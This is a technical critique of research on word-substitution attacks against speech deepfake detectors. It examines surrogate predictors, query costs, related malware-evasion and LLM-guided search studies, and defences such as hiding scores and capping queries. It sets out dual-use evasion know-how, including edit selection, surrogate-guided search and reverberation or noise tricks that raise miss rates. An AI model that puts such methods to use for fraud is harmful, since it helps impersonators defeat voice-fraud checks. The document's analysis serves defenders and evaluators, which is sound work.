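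None of the 15 features measures silence, which is a serious gap in the regression because silence is a strong cue in ASVspoof 2019. Changing a word can shift a pause or alter how a clip begins and ends, and the difference in duration mixes these changes with changes in the speech itself. Some of the effect attributed to duration or spectrogram distance could therefore be due to silence.

The features also don't record which speech sounds an edit adds or removes. Phoneme perplexity shows only how predictable the sounds are. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, a study by Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen, builds a detector in which the sounds matter explicitly. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* writes the probability of a spoof as a weighted sum,

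P(spoof) = w(1)P(1) + … + w(M)P(M),

where w(i) is the prevalence of one class of sounds in the clip and P(i) is the probability of a spoof judging by that class.

Under this formula, a small edit could change a label. In an invented clip of 42 sounds, about the average in TAPAS, consonants such as "t" and "s" might each give a spoof probability of 0.8 and all other sounds 0.3. With 18 such consonants, the formula gives the clip a spoof probability of 0.51, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 labels it spoof. If new wording reduces these consonants to 16 of 42 sounds, the probability falls to 0.49 and the clip passes as genuine.

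*Why Do You Say It Like That?* (Taylor, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) used a detector's gradients to estimate how much each sound contributed to the detector's decisions on ASVspoof 5. The importance of a sound depended on the system that had produced the speech. For the vowel in "go", the system explained 13.5% of the variation in importance, the largest share for any sound. Pauses and other non-speech accounted for 7% to 25% of the total importance, depending on the system. The most informative sounds also differed between speakers.

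The two studies' apparent disagreement about vowels may come from measuring different things. The detector by Chhibber and colleagues gives vowels less weight than consonants. Taylor and colleagues ranked sounds by how much their importance varied between spoofing systems, and a sound's importance can vary a lot without being the highest on average. They also caution that their method does not establish causes, and they analysed only one detector. The method requires access to the detector's internals, so an outside attacker could not use it on a closed product.

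If a sound's importance varies with the synthetic voice, a single coefficient for all nine voices in TAPAS would average effects that differ in size and perhaps in direction. This may partly explain why most of the linguistic and acoustic coefficients are so small. Nguyen and colleagues could test this with their existing data by fitting a separate regression to each detector-voice pair, using measures of silence and of the sounds in each clip as predictors.

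## How accurately the features predict the decision

The regression shows which features accompany a bona fide label, but not how well they predict it. To measure this, Nguyen and colleagues trained six standard classifiers on the engineered features and compared the predictions with the detectors' decisions on edited clips. The best F1 was 76.5%, but a table of each detector's usual decision for each voice would score about 74%.

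### The six classifiers

The table gives the published results in per cent.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 74.70 | 78.39 | 76.50 |
| LightGBM | 72.98 | 77.00 | 74.94 |
| AdaBoost | 70.30 | 77.82 | 73.87 |
| Random forest | 64.28 | 76.88 | 70.02 |
| Logistic regression | 66.82 | 71.54 | 69.10 |
| SVM with a polynomial kernel | 46.83 | 97.00 | 63.16 |

The first four classifiers combine many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The first question might be whether a clip's encoder similarity is above 0.9, and the next might be about the spectrogram distance. Each path through the questions ends in a prediction. A random forest trains its trees separately on random samples of the data and combines their predictions.

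Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. AdaBoost gives more weight to the cases that the earlier trees got wrong. XGBoost and LightGBM fit each new tree to the remaining error and add its output to the earlier trees' combined output.

Trees can also capture combinations of features. If large changes in sound help against CLAD but not against RawNet2, a tree can split on the detector first and then use spectrogram distance only for CLAD. A logistic regression gives spectrogram distance one coefficient for all detectors, unless someone adds the combination by hand. This may explain part of the seven-point gap between logistic regression and XGBoost.

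The support vector machine (SVM), which draws a curved boundary between the two classes, did worst. Its recall was high, at 97%, only because it labelled almost everything bona fide.

### Missing details of the evaluation

Nguyen and colleagues don't state how many clips they used to train and test the classifiers, how they split the clips, or what share the detectors had labelled bona fide. They also don't give the classifiers' settings or specify which of the 15 features they used. They report no test on a detector absent from the training data, and no results without the three model-level features (encoder similarity and the detector's two F1 scores).

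In the research checklist published with the paper, Nguyen and colleagues answered "yes" to questions about data splits and settings, and cited the section on the attack experiments and the appendix. Those parts cover the attacks but not the predictors. The paper links to a public code repository, where readers could look for the predictors' split and settings. Other researchers could run the missing tests if they had the features and decisions for each clip.

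The published scores limit the possible class balance. The SVM had a recall of 97.00% and a precision of 46.83%, so it labelled 97.00/46.83, or 2.07, clips bona fide for every clip that the detectors accepted. It can't have labelled more clips bona fide than the test set contained, so the detectors accepted at most 1/2.07, or 48.3%, of the test clips. If all six classifiers were tested on the same set, that set was not evenly balanced between accepted and rejected clips.

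The 48.3% limit also helps establish which label the scores describe. The caption to these results in Nguyen and colleagues' May 2025 preprint describes the models as approximating the detector's bona fide prediction. The detectors labelled more than half of the edited clips "spoof", so scores for that label would probably have broken the limit.

### What an F1 of 76.5% means

The calculations from here on are not in the paper. They reconstruct the missing figures from the results of the 108 attack experiments.

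Averaged over those experiments, the detectors' accuracy under attack was 56.2%, so they labelled the other 43.8% of the edited clips bona fide. This is the base rate for the predictors if every experiment contributed equally and the test set had the same mix as the full dataset. The 43.8% includes transcripts whose original clip the detector had already missed. If the researchers left those out, the base rate is the average attack success rate, 42.2%.

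Of 1,000 edited clips, the detectors accepted about 438. With a recall of 78.39%, XGBoost identified 343 of these and missed 95. With a precision of 74.70%, it labelled about 459 clips bona fide, 116 of them wrongly.

| | Detector: bona fide | Detector: spoof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost: bona fide | 343 | 116 | 459 |
| XGBoost: spoof | 95 | 446 | 541 |
| Total | 438 | 562 | 1,000 |

XGBoost's predictions matched the detectors' decisions on 789 of the 1,000 clips, a fidelity of 78.9%. Always predicting "spoof" would match on 562. About one in four of XGBoost's "bona fide" predictions was wrong.

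F1 scores need a similar baseline. A program that labelled every clip bona fide would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate, 43.8%, which gives an F1 of 60.9%. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) that a classifier with no information does best on F1 by labelling everything positive, so about 61% is the best score possible here without using the features. The SVM scores only two points above that, and XGBoost is about 40% of the way from there to a perfect score.

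F1 also changes with the base rate, even if a predictor is no better or worse at recognising either class. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) includes a derivation of how F1 falls as the positive class becomes rarer. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, gives a version of the formula that allows a comparison at any chosen base rate. If r is recall, f is the share of clips rejected by the detector that the predictor wrongly labels bona fide, and π is the base rate, then

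F1 = 2r / (2r + f(1 − π)/π + 1 − r).

For XGBoost, r is 78.4% and f is 116/562, or 20.6%. With r and f fixed at these values, F1 would be 60.5% if the detector accepted 20.4% of the edited clips, as RawNet2 did, and 81.3% if it accepted 58.7%, as AASIST-2 did. A pooled score therefore depends heavily on which detectors and voices were in the test. These F1 values are not estimates of how well XGBoost predicted each detector, because its actual r and f surely differ between detectors.

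### A table of detectors and voices

The harder comparison is with a predictor that ignores the transcript. For each of the 27 detector-voice pairs, it predicts "bona fide" for every clip if the detector accepted more than half of the edited clips, and "spoof" otherwise.

Suppose each pair contributes 1,000 edited clips, 250 from each of the four word-substitution programs. Most clips passed in 13 pairs, and most failed in 14.

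| Detector | Pairs where most clips passed | Average share that passed | Other pairs | Average share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST-2 | 7 | 69.0% | 2 | 22.6% |
| CLAD | 5 | 70.5% | 4 | 29.4% |
| RawNet2 | 1 | 79.7% | 8 | 13.0% |
| All three | 13 | 70.4% | 14 | 19.1% |

The table predicts "bona fide" for 13,000 clips, of which about 9,150 passed, so its precision is 70.4%. About 2,670 more clips passed in the 14 pairs where it predicts "spoof", so its recall is 9,150 out of 11,820, or 77.4%. Its F1 is 73.7%.

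AdaBoost had almost the same precision, recall and F1 as the lookup table, which ignores the transcript. Three classifiers did worse than the table, and only LightGBM and XGBoost did clearly better. The table agreed with the detectors on 75.9% of clips, and XGBoost on 78.9%. If these reconstructions are right, the engineered features helped XGBoost predict about 31 more decisions correctly per 1,000 than the table did.

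A second table also accounts for which of the four substitution programs produced the edit. It has 108 entries, one for each experiment, and its F1 rises to 75.3%. The program is not one of the engineered features, but a classifier could partly infer it from them. For example, TextFooler's edits tend to preserve less of the measured meaning than PWWS's.

| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
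| Always bona fide | 43.8 | 100 | 60.9 |
| Majority outcome for each detector-voice pair | 70.4 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| AdaBoost | 70.3 | 77.8 | 73.9 |
| Majority outcome for each experiment | 71.9 | 79.0 | 75.3 |
| XGBoost | 74.7 | 78.4 | 76.5 |

These tables would score a higher F1 with a lower decision threshold. Lipton and colleagues showed that, for a classifier whose probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1. For the table of pairs, that is about 37%. Lowering the threshold from 50% to this value adds four pairs to the bona fide predictions and raises the F1 to 74.6%. The same adjustment brings the table of 108 experiments to 76.0%, half a point below XGBoost. XGBoost might benefit from a lower threshold too, so the unadjusted scores are probably the fairer comparison.

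### How far to trust the comparison

Both lookup tables use the same results for making predictions and for testing them, which usually makes a predictor look more accurate than it is. The effect here is tiny because each pair covers thousands of edited clips. A table built from half of them would make nearly identical predictions.

Plausible changes to the other assumptions affect the F1 more, but still not by much. One published row, for CLAD with Kokoro's American male voice, looks wrong, as noted earlier. Without it, that pair moves to the "spoof" side and the table of pairs has an F1 of 72.5%. If the researchers tested only clips whose originals the detector had caught, the F1 is 72.7%. An unequal mix of pairs could change the F1 by more, in either direction.

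The classifiers could have learned such a table from the three model-level features, which are constant for each pair of detector and voice. The two F1 scores identify the detector, and encoder similarity then identifies the voice, unless two voices have exactly the same value. A decision tree can therefore isolate any pair with a few yes-or-no questions and predict its usual outcome without considering the edit.

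The classifiers could have learned the table if the researchers divided the clips at random, because every pair would then appear in both training and testing. If the researchers kept some pairs entirely for testing, no classifier could have looked up the answers for those pairs, and an F1 of 76.5% would be a much stronger result. The weak scores of the random forest and logistic regression leave the second possibility open, since a random forest trained on all the pairs should be able to match the table. However, restrictive settings could also explain the random forest's score, and AdaBoost's close match with the table suggests a random split.

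XGBoost probably learned something beyond the pair. Its lead of 2.8 points over the table is unlikely to be due to chance if the researchers tested it on a fifth of the roughly 155,000 edited clips. But some of that lead may come from the share of words changed, because failed searches seem to replace more words.

### The same problem in medical research

Medical researchers have argued over a similar problem. Suppose a phone app records each of 50 people many times and a classifier learns to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the recordings. If recordings from the same person appear in both training and testing, the classifier can match the test recording to that person and output their diagnosis without learning anything about the disease. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, call this identity confounding. They describe earlier work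 in which classifiers stayed accurate even after researchers shuffled the diagnoses between people, so that the labels were unrelated to disease.

The usual remedy is to put all of a person's recordings on one side of the split. Little and colleagues objected in 2017 that this can make a classifier look worse than it is. If people differ greatly, a classifier may do badly on new people because its training data had too little variety, not because it relied on identity. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore proposed a test that works with either kind of split. They shuffle the labels between people many times, retrain the classifier each time, and compare these scores with its score on the real labels. A classifier that recognises the disease should do better with the real labels. If a random split still gives good scores on shuffled labels, the classifier must be recognising people.

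Detector-voice pairs correspond to people here, except that a person either has the disease or doesn't, while most pairs include both accepted and rejected clips. The equivalent test would shuffle the detectors' decisions within each pair, so that the pair still predicted the decision as well as before but the edit did not. If XGBoost's F1 stayed at about 76% after the shuffle, the edit's features would have contributed nothing. If it fell to about 74%, they would have contributed a little. A much larger fall would mean that the lookup table is a poor account of what XGBoost learned.

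### Results that would show more than a lookup

A simpler check needs no retraining. For each pair, a researcher could calculate how often XGBoost gives a randomly chosen accepted clip a higher bona fide probability than a randomly chosen rejected one. The table of pairs gives all of a pair's clips the same probability, so it would score 50%. An average well above 50% across pairs would show that XGBoost can distinguish between edits of the same pair. The researcher should repeat the check without the share of words changed, in case the score depends on the length of the search.

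F1 would be a poor measure for this check. The F5 voice passed CLAD about 92% of the time, so a program that always predicted "bona fide" for that pair would have an F1 of 96%.

Another useful test would be to remove the three model-level features. If F1 stayed near 76%, that would be strong evidence against the lookup explanation. A steep drop would be ambiguous, because the same edit can pass one detector and fail another, and a predictor with no information about the detector can't account for that.

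The researchers could check whether the predictors work on an unfamiliar detector by training them on two of the three detectors and testing them on the third. A lookup table that averages each voice's results on two detectors and predicts the majority outcome for the third does badly. Its F1 is far below 74%, and for two of the three detectors it is also far below the F1 of a program that always predicts "bona fide".

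| Detector left out | Table of voices | Always bona fide |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST-2 | 36.8 | 74.0 |
| CLAD | 31.4 | 68.6 |
| RawNet2 | 38.4 | 33.9 |

A predictor that clearly beat both columns for all three detectors would have learned something that carries over from one detector to another. It might still rely mainly on encoder similarity, if tightly clustered voices resist attack on every detector, but it would have learned a general relationship rather than memorised a list. A poor result would be less conclusive, because Little and colleagues' objection is especially strong when the training data include only two detectors, and a fair test would need many more.

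## Does an accurate predictor make an attack possible?

An attacker who can predict a detector's decisions still has to turn those predictions into clips that pass. From the F1 of 76.5%, Nguyen and colleagues concluded that their predictors "can enable the development of grey-box or black-box adversarial attacks". The attacker would edit a transcript, use the predictor instead of the detector to judge each edit, and submit only the best clip. Nguyen and colleagues did not run this attack. Their conclusion depends on five assumptions:

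1. An attacker can compute the features without the access that the predictor is meant to replace.
2. Training labels don't cost too many queries.
3. The predictor can tell better edits from worse ones for a single detector and voice.
4. It stays accurate on clips that the attacker picks because they scored highly.
5. It saves enough queries to be worth building.

### Computing the features from outside

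An outside attacker can compute the 12 linguistic and acoustic features but not encoder similarity, which requires the detector's embeddings. Anyone who can extract those embeddings usually has a copy of the detector and could run TAPAS on it without a predictor.

An attacker who targets one detector and one voice can train a predictor on that pair alone and drop all three model-level features without losing information, because those features are the same for every edit. But the published F1 comes from data on 27 detector-voice pairs, and nobody has reported how well a predictor trained on a single pair would do.

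To use the acoustic features, the attacker must synthesise every candidate, which takes Kokoro less than a tenth of a second per clip. The attacker must then submit the same recording they measured, because a new reading of the same words could get a different label.

An attacker also can't set the features directly. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes an attack on models that classify rows of a table. The attack trains a neural network to imitate the target's probabilities, then adjusts the values in the row, treating all of them as free to change. In speech, a transcript edit that makes a clip 0.3 seconds longer changes other features too, so the attacker has to generate real edits and choose among them.

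### Getting the training labels

The searches that produced the predictors' training data probably took more than nine million queries, and an attacker who could make that many would not need a predictor.

But most of those queries were used to find successful edits. An attacker could instead submit random edits and get one label per query. Research on malware suggests that a few thousand labels may be enough to imitate some detectors. *The Power of MEME* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2023) used surrogates to help create malware that evades detection. One surrogate agreed with its target on more than 98% of labels after 2,048 queries, compared with 25,000 queries in earlier work.

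For the same target, the two models agreed much less on which features mattered, and this target was also harder to evade. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that high agreement with an antivirus product does not show that a surrogate has recovered the product's real decision boundary. A speech predictor is also limited by its few features, because more labels can't supply information that those features lack.

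The attacker could also avoid querying the target by taking the labels from an open detector. But that detector is already a substitute for the target and scores audio directly, so it's hard to see what a feature-based predictor would add.

### Ranking edits for one detector and one voice

A fraudster normally faces one detector and needs one particular voice, so they have to choose which edit to submit. The F1 score is a weak measure of how well a predictor can guide that choice. A table of the usual outcome for each pair of detector and voice comes within three F1 points of XGBoost, even though it gives every edit for a pair the same score.

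XGBoost did beat the table, so it may have learned something about the edits themselves. The regression gives a rough idea of how much there is to learn. Suppose 4% of edits pass a certain detector. If the coefficient for spectrogram distance holds within that pair, an edit one standard deviation above average in spectrogram distance has a 4.9% chance of passing, and an edit two standard deviations above has a 5.9% chance. Decision trees could find stronger patterns, particularly if they were trained on one pair instead of averaging over nine voices, but it is unknown whether they would.

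### Why the best-scoring edits disappoint

Selection error arises when someone picks the candidates with the highest predicted scores, since some of them are there only because the predictor overestimated them.

In an invented set of 100 edited transcripts, each transcript has some chance of producing a clip that passes, because synthesis is partly random. The chance is 20% for 90 of them and 40% for the other ten. Within each group, the predictor's estimate is correct for 80% of the transcripts, 20 percentage points too high for 10% and 20 points too low for 10%. These errors cancel out, so the average estimate equals the average true chance, 22%.

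| Predicted chance | Transcripts | Number with too high a prediction | Average true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 40% | 17 | 9 | 29% |
| 20% | 73 | 0 | 20% |
| 0% | 9 | 0 | 20% |

All ten of the overrated transcripts are among the 18 with the highest predictions. An attacker who submits those 18 expects 41% to pass, but because of this selection error, only 30% will on average. That is still better than the 22% that would pass if the attacker chose at random.

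A search can also make a predictor less accurate by leading to clips unlike those in the training data. Because TAPAS searches stop as soon as they succeed, a predictor trained on their results would probably learn to favour one-word edits. Yet random one-word edits rarely fooled AASIST-2. The predictor could therefore choose edits badly even if its F1 on finished searches were excellent.

Training on random edits would avoid that trap. An attacker with some access to the target could also correct the predictor during the search. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, did this against text classifiers with Bayesian optimisation. Their surrogate estimates a score for each candidate and how uncertain that estimate is. The program favours candidates with a high expected improvement,

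EI(x) = E[max(g(x) − g*, 0)],

where g(x) is the candidate's unknown score and g* is the best score so far. It queries the target on those candidates, adds the answers to the surrogate's data and repeats. An overrated candidate then costs one query, and the answer helps to correct the surrogate. This makes better use of queries, but it can't replace them.

### A detector that few edits pass

The predictor's usefulness also depends on the base rate. If π is the share of candidates that pass, r the predictor's recall and f the share of failing candidates that it wrongly labels bona fide, then the share of its choices that pass is

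precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

For XGBoost, r is 78.4% and f, reconstructed from the attack results, is about 20.6%. If these rates carried over to a detector that only 4% of candidates pass, then out of 1,000 candidates, XGBoost would label as bona fide about 31 of the 40 that pass and 198 of the 960 that fail. Only about 14% of the candidates it chose (31 of 229) would pass.

| Candidates that pass | XGBoost's choices that pass | Submissions per success, random choice | Submissions per success, XGBoost's choices |
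|---|---|---|---|
| 43.8% | 75% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 49% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 4% | 14% | 25 | 7.3 |
| 1% | 3.7% | 100 | 27 |

Such low rates are realistic. With OpenAI's voice, TAPAS succeeded on only 4 of 100 transcripts against the commercial product API-B. Each attack was a search over edits, so the share of individual edits that passed must have been even lower.

The 14% estimate is probably too high, because XGBoost's error rates come from pooled data in which much of the task was to tell easy pairs from hard ones. The lookup table can't rank edits at all, yet with its recall of 77.4% and f of about 25%, the same arithmetic gives a pass rate of 11% for its choices. But it would label either all or none of the candidates for this detector bona fide, so an attacker who followed it would do no better than 4%.

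Still, a modest improvement can help an attacker who can try many times. If 4% of clips pass, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 34%, assuming the attempts are independent. That chance rises to 46% if 6% of clips pass, and to 78% if 14% do. A fraudster who calls thousands of people can therefore profit from a poor predictor, though one with a single try at a bank would still probably fail.

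### Whether a predictor saves queries

TAPAS needs about 60 queries per transcript without a predictor. Suppose that training a predictor takes 2,048 queries, as in the malware example, and that the predictor cuts each search to 20 queries. It would save 40 queries per transcript, so it would reduce the total only if the attacker had at least 52 transcripts. For a scam script of 20 sentences, the direct search would take fewer queries.

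The best evidence that prediction can reduce the number of queries comes from attacks on text classifiers. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, trained a logistic regression on all earlier queries, including failed ones, to estimate which words were worth changing. They also narrowed the choice of synonyms. On IMDB film reviews, the two changes together cut the queries used by TextFooler's greedy search from 1,134 to 404 per review, with almost the same success. The regression alone cut them to 430.

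Li and Yang report an overall saving of 3 to 30 times, but for greedy search the saving ranged from 1.8 to 2.8 times across three datasets. The larger savings were over a slower genetic search, whose baseline figures they took from another paper.

TAPAS would probably gain less from this idea. A greedy search first removes each word in turn to see how much it matters, which takes one query per word. The IMDB reviews average 215 words and the TAPAS transcripts about 11, so skipping this step entirely would save TAPAS about 11 of 60 queries.

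Lee and colleagues tested their method on sentence-length film reviews, which are closer to the TAPAS transcripts. Against one classifier, it needed 67 queries compared with TextFooler's 115, and it succeeded more often (95.7% compared with 89.2%). Across three classifiers, it used 25% to 49% fewer queries than TextFooler and PWWS. If TAPAS reduced its queries as much, it would still need at least 30 per transcript.

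A predictor would help an attacker most where direct search is impossible, such as during a phone call. The attacker would need to have already collected the labels from another service that uses the same detector.

### Tree-based surrogates in malware research

Tree-based surrogates have supported attacks on other kinds of detector. Asimopoulos, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate-guided adversarial attacks*, trained XGBoost and neural networks to imitate a target whose internals the attacker couldn't see. Attacks built on these surrogates did about as well as standard black-box methods.

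*Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (Boutsikas, Eren and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the attack that Nguyen and colleagues proposed, because its attacker sees none of the target's outputs. Boutsikas, Eren and colleagues trained a decision tree as the surrogate and a neural network as the target, on separate parts of one dataset. The attacker knew which features the target used. The tree had an F1 of 91.6% against the true labels, compared with XGBoost's 76.5% for speech.

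The researchers searched for small changes to each malware file that would make the tree label it harmless. They found such changes for about 52% of the files, but the target mostly didn't share the tree's weakness, and only 8.8% evaded it. (The paper describes the 8.8% both as a share of the altered files and as a share of all the malware.) For 71% of the files that fooled the tree, the only change needed was setting a flag to show that the file had a signed certificate. Boutsikas and colleagues suspect that one change was often enough because the tree uses yes-or-no splits.

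Random changes evaded the target 5.3% of the time, so the guided search seems to have helped a little. However, the researchers had also checked the random changes against the tree, so the comparison shows the value of a better search, not of having a surrogate. They also give no evasion rate for unaltered malware, some of which the target would have missed anyway.

*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) has a more useful baseline, which is to change files at random. It trained an attack program against gradient-boosted trees, the family of models that includes XGBoost. The program evaded the trees 53.84% of the time, but leading antivirus products only 2.31% of the time. Random use of the same file changes evaded those products 11.65% of the time, about five times as often, so training on the surrogate had made the attack worse than chance.

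### A search that learns from the detector's scores

*FoeGlass* shows how much an attacker can gain by choosing the words of synthetic speech, provided the detector returns a score for every attempt. A language model writes a short passage, a text-to-speech system reads it, and the detector gives its probability that the clip is bona fide. The language model then writes another passage from a prompt containing the 20 highest-scoring attempts and the 20 latest failures, along with their scores and the reasoning behind them.

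A second signal keeps the model from repeating itself. The program compares the new clip's embedding with those of all earlier clips and prompts the model for more variety if the closest match is nearly identical. Against one detector, 63% of clips passed with the signal and 7% without it.

The experiments used 500 clips for each combination of detector and speech generator, and repeated every run five times. As a baseline, the same language model wrote passages without feedback. The table shows some of the false acceptance rates, in per cent. The detectors are transformers that classify spectrograms, and "constant-Q" and "mel" are two ways of spacing the frequencies.

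| Speech generator | Detector and its training data | No feedback | Feedback | Feedback and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS-v2 | Constant-Q, VoxCelebSpoof | 2.2 | 80.7 | 96.3 |
| XTTS-v2 | Mel, ASVspoof 5 | 23.1 | 12.9 | 68.1 |
| XTTS-v2 | Audio Spectrogram Transformer, ASVspoof 5 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| VITS | Constant-Q, ASVspoof 5 | 16.9 | 74.2 | 81.3 |
| Kokoro | Mel, VoxCelebSpoof | 0 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
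| Kokoro | Constant-Q, VoxCelebSpoof | 0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The gains are often very large, but the search failed against some detectors. It worked against newer and larger ones, including DF_Arena_1B, a detector from 2025, where the share of Kokoro clips that passed rose from 0.6% to 27.2%. The paper did not test commercial products.

These rates count every clip, while the TAPAS success rates count transcripts for which a search eventually succeeded. They may still overstate the number of separate weaknesses, because the language model was prompted to make only small changes after a success. The model could also write about any topic, whereas a fraudster who needs a victim to transfer money has much less freedom.

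The results partly support the predictor attack, because they show that the content of synthetic speech can carry a learnable pattern, strong enough in one case to raise the pass rate more than thirtyfold. But the language model learned that pattern from the target's own scores, one query at a time, so the results don't show whether a predictor could replace those queries. The clips also transferred to detectors that the search had not queried, but this is evidence for attacks built on a full substitute detector, which scores the audio itself.

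The clips were also good training data. The researchers collected VITS clips by attacking RawNetLite, a small open detector, and used them to retrain both RawNetLite and AASIST. They tested the retrained detectors on ordinary VITS clips. The figures in the results table are labelled accuracy, but they make sense only as percentage error rates.

| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on baseline clips | Retrained on clips from the search |
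|---|---|---|---|
| RawNetLite | 49.6 | 29.6 | 8.2 |
| AASIST | 15.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

AASIST improved even though the search had never queried it. Its starting figure of 15.2% matches the paper's result for XTTS-v2 rather than VITS, so one of the labels may be wrong. The test included no genuine speech, so a detector that had only become more likely to label any audio as spoofed would also have improved. The test also included no new search against the retrained detectors.

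### An experiment that would settle the question

A company that owns a detector could test the predictor attack directly. It would take a few thousand transcripts and set some aside for the final test. For each transcript, a program would make perhaps 50 edited versions, fixing the number of replacements in advance and choosing the words at random. This removes the link between short edits and successful searches. The company would synthesise each version once and keep the recording.

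Next, the tester trains predictors for one detector-voice pair on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled clips, and counts each label as a query. The predictors can use only features an outsider could compute. The tester then uses several methods to pick one clip for each held-out transcript.

| How the tester picks the clip | What its pass rate shows |
|---|---|
| A new reading of the original transcript | How often a clip passes without an edit |
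| A random edit | The base rate |
| The edit that the predictor scores highest | What the predictor adds |
| The edit that an open substitute detector scores highest | Whether an attacker would need the predictor at all |
| The edit that the target scores highest | The best result possible with these edits |

The tester must not use the target detector to make the first four choices. Korgialas and colleagues rule out using it even to adjust an attack's settings, and Liao and colleagues fixed all settings with their surrogates and validation data before they tested any target. Once the choices are final, the tester can run the target on every edit, which an outside attacker could not do.

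With the complete scores, the tester could also measure selection error. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* calculates fidelity only on unaltered inputs. Here the tester should calculate it over all the edited clips, then over only those the predictor ranked first. If fidelity is 80% on the first set and 30% on the second, the predictor is unreliable on the clips an attacker would choose.

A small gain is easy to miss with too few transcripts. The tester needs about 125 transcripts per method for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 14% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,900 for a rise from 4% to 6%. The tester should repeat the experiment on many detector-voice pairs, including some where few edits pass, and report each pair separately so that differences between pairs can't inflate the result.

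Nguyen and colleagues may be able to run a rougher version without any new queries. Each TAPAS search scored dozens of edits of the same transcript. If they kept the clips and scores, they could train a predictor on some transcripts and test whether it identifies the edits of the other transcripts that passed.

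## What limited access means for defence

A detector's owner can limit what outsiders learn about it by hiding the parameters, returning labels without scores, capping the number of queries or looking for suspicious ones. These measures obstruct attackers who need information from the target detector. They do much less against someone who prepares a clip on another detector and submits it once, so defence also depends on the detector itself and the procedures around it.

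### Keeping the detector secret

Hiding a detector's parameters denies attackers exact gradients, and experiments in *MixedTruth* show how much this can matter. The detector in these experiments judges a recording's speech and background sound separately, and the attacker tries to make a partly or wholly synthetic recording pass as entirely genuine. An evasion counts as usable only if the recording also keeps most of its words, still sounds like the same speaker and contains little added noise.

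| The attacker has | Clips that got the wanted label | Usable evasions |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's parameters | 75% to 99% | 22% to 27% |
| A surrogate trained on the same data | 12.6% | 1.1% |
| Labels from 100 queries | 100% | 0.1% |
| Labels from 1,000 queries | 100% | 5.3% |
| Labels from 5,000 queries | 99.8% | 9.8% |

The usable shares are probably too low, because many clips would likely have failed the automatic check on the words without any attack. The average score on that check was only 61% even when the added noise was about 30,000 times weaker than the signal. Still, the gap between the first row and the others is large.

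Keeping a detector secret does not protect it against weaknesses that anyone can exploit without access to it. Adding the echo of a large room to the speech raised the share of malicious recordings that the *MixedTruth* detector missed from 4.7% to 22.4%. For Nes2Net-X, a strong open detector, louder background sound raised the share missed from 30.3% to 59.2%. Secrecy also does not stop TAPAS, which needs only the detector's answers.

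Secrecy also protects a detector less well than it protects an encrypted message. Since Auguste Kerckhoffs's work in the 1880s, cryptographers have assumed that an enemy will learn how a cipher works, so they make its security depend on a key that users can replace. A detector has no such key, so if its parameters leak, the owner has to retrain it.

Secrecy may hurt outside testers most. To save queries and money, Nguyen and colleagues tested the commercial products with only one word-substitution program and 100 transcripts per voice. They succeeded 4 times in 100 against API-B, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%. They also couldn't measure encoder similarity for the commercial products, because they had no access to the embeddings.

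Publishing a detector lets attackers practise offline, where no one can count their queries. Nguyen and colleagues faced a similar choice about whether to release their attack code. They acknowledged that it could help criminals, but judged releasing it essential for reproducing the results and building stronger detectors.

A commercial vendor could sensibly compromise by keeping the detector's parameters private but letting independent testers query it for free, see its scores and publish what they find. This preserves most of the benefit in the table, and buyers don't have to rely on the vendor's own figures.

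### Labels instead of scores

Without scores, a search like TAPAS has nothing to guide it, but labels are still useful to an attacker. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), a study of speaker recognition, notes that earlier attacks used both similarity scores and plain decisions.

The label-only attack in *MixedTruth* works much like the Boundary Attack. After 100 queries, the added noise was on average stronger than the signal. After 5,000, the noise was still about an eighth as strong as the signal, and only 0.5% of the attacks on synthetic speech without background sound were usable. Withholding scores therefore seriously hinders attacks that alter a waveform.

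Returning only labels, without scores, is a smaller obstacle to an attacker who changes the words than to one who perturbs the audio. Every candidate is clean synthetic speech from the start, and the attacker can keep submitting edits until one passes. Training a feature-based predictor of the detector's decisions also requires only labels.

Labels may also be enough to copy a model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, trained copies of an image classifier on its outputs for 25,000 pictures. The copies reached 60.5% accuracy whether they learned from scores or labels. Scores usually let a copy learn from fewer queries, but an attacker who can make enough queries may not need them.

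Customers also have legitimate uses for scores. The best entry in ASVspoof 5 ranked clips well but accepted every spoof at the expected threshold. A customer who received scores could correct this fault by changing the threshold, but one who received only labels could not. A vendor might therefore give scores to verified business customers but not to anonymous users, and a bank's callers don't need to see either scores or labels.

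### Limiting queries

A cap on queries makes some searches fail that would otherwise have succeeded. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which concerns score-based attacks, counts an attack as failed if it exhausts the query budget before the label changes. TAPAS averages about 60 queries for one short transcript, so a cap of 20 would cut off an average search a third of the way through. Kamel and colleagues describe another audio attack, SiFDetectCracker, which alters the silences and background noise around speech. It succeeded more than 80% of the time but needed many queries.

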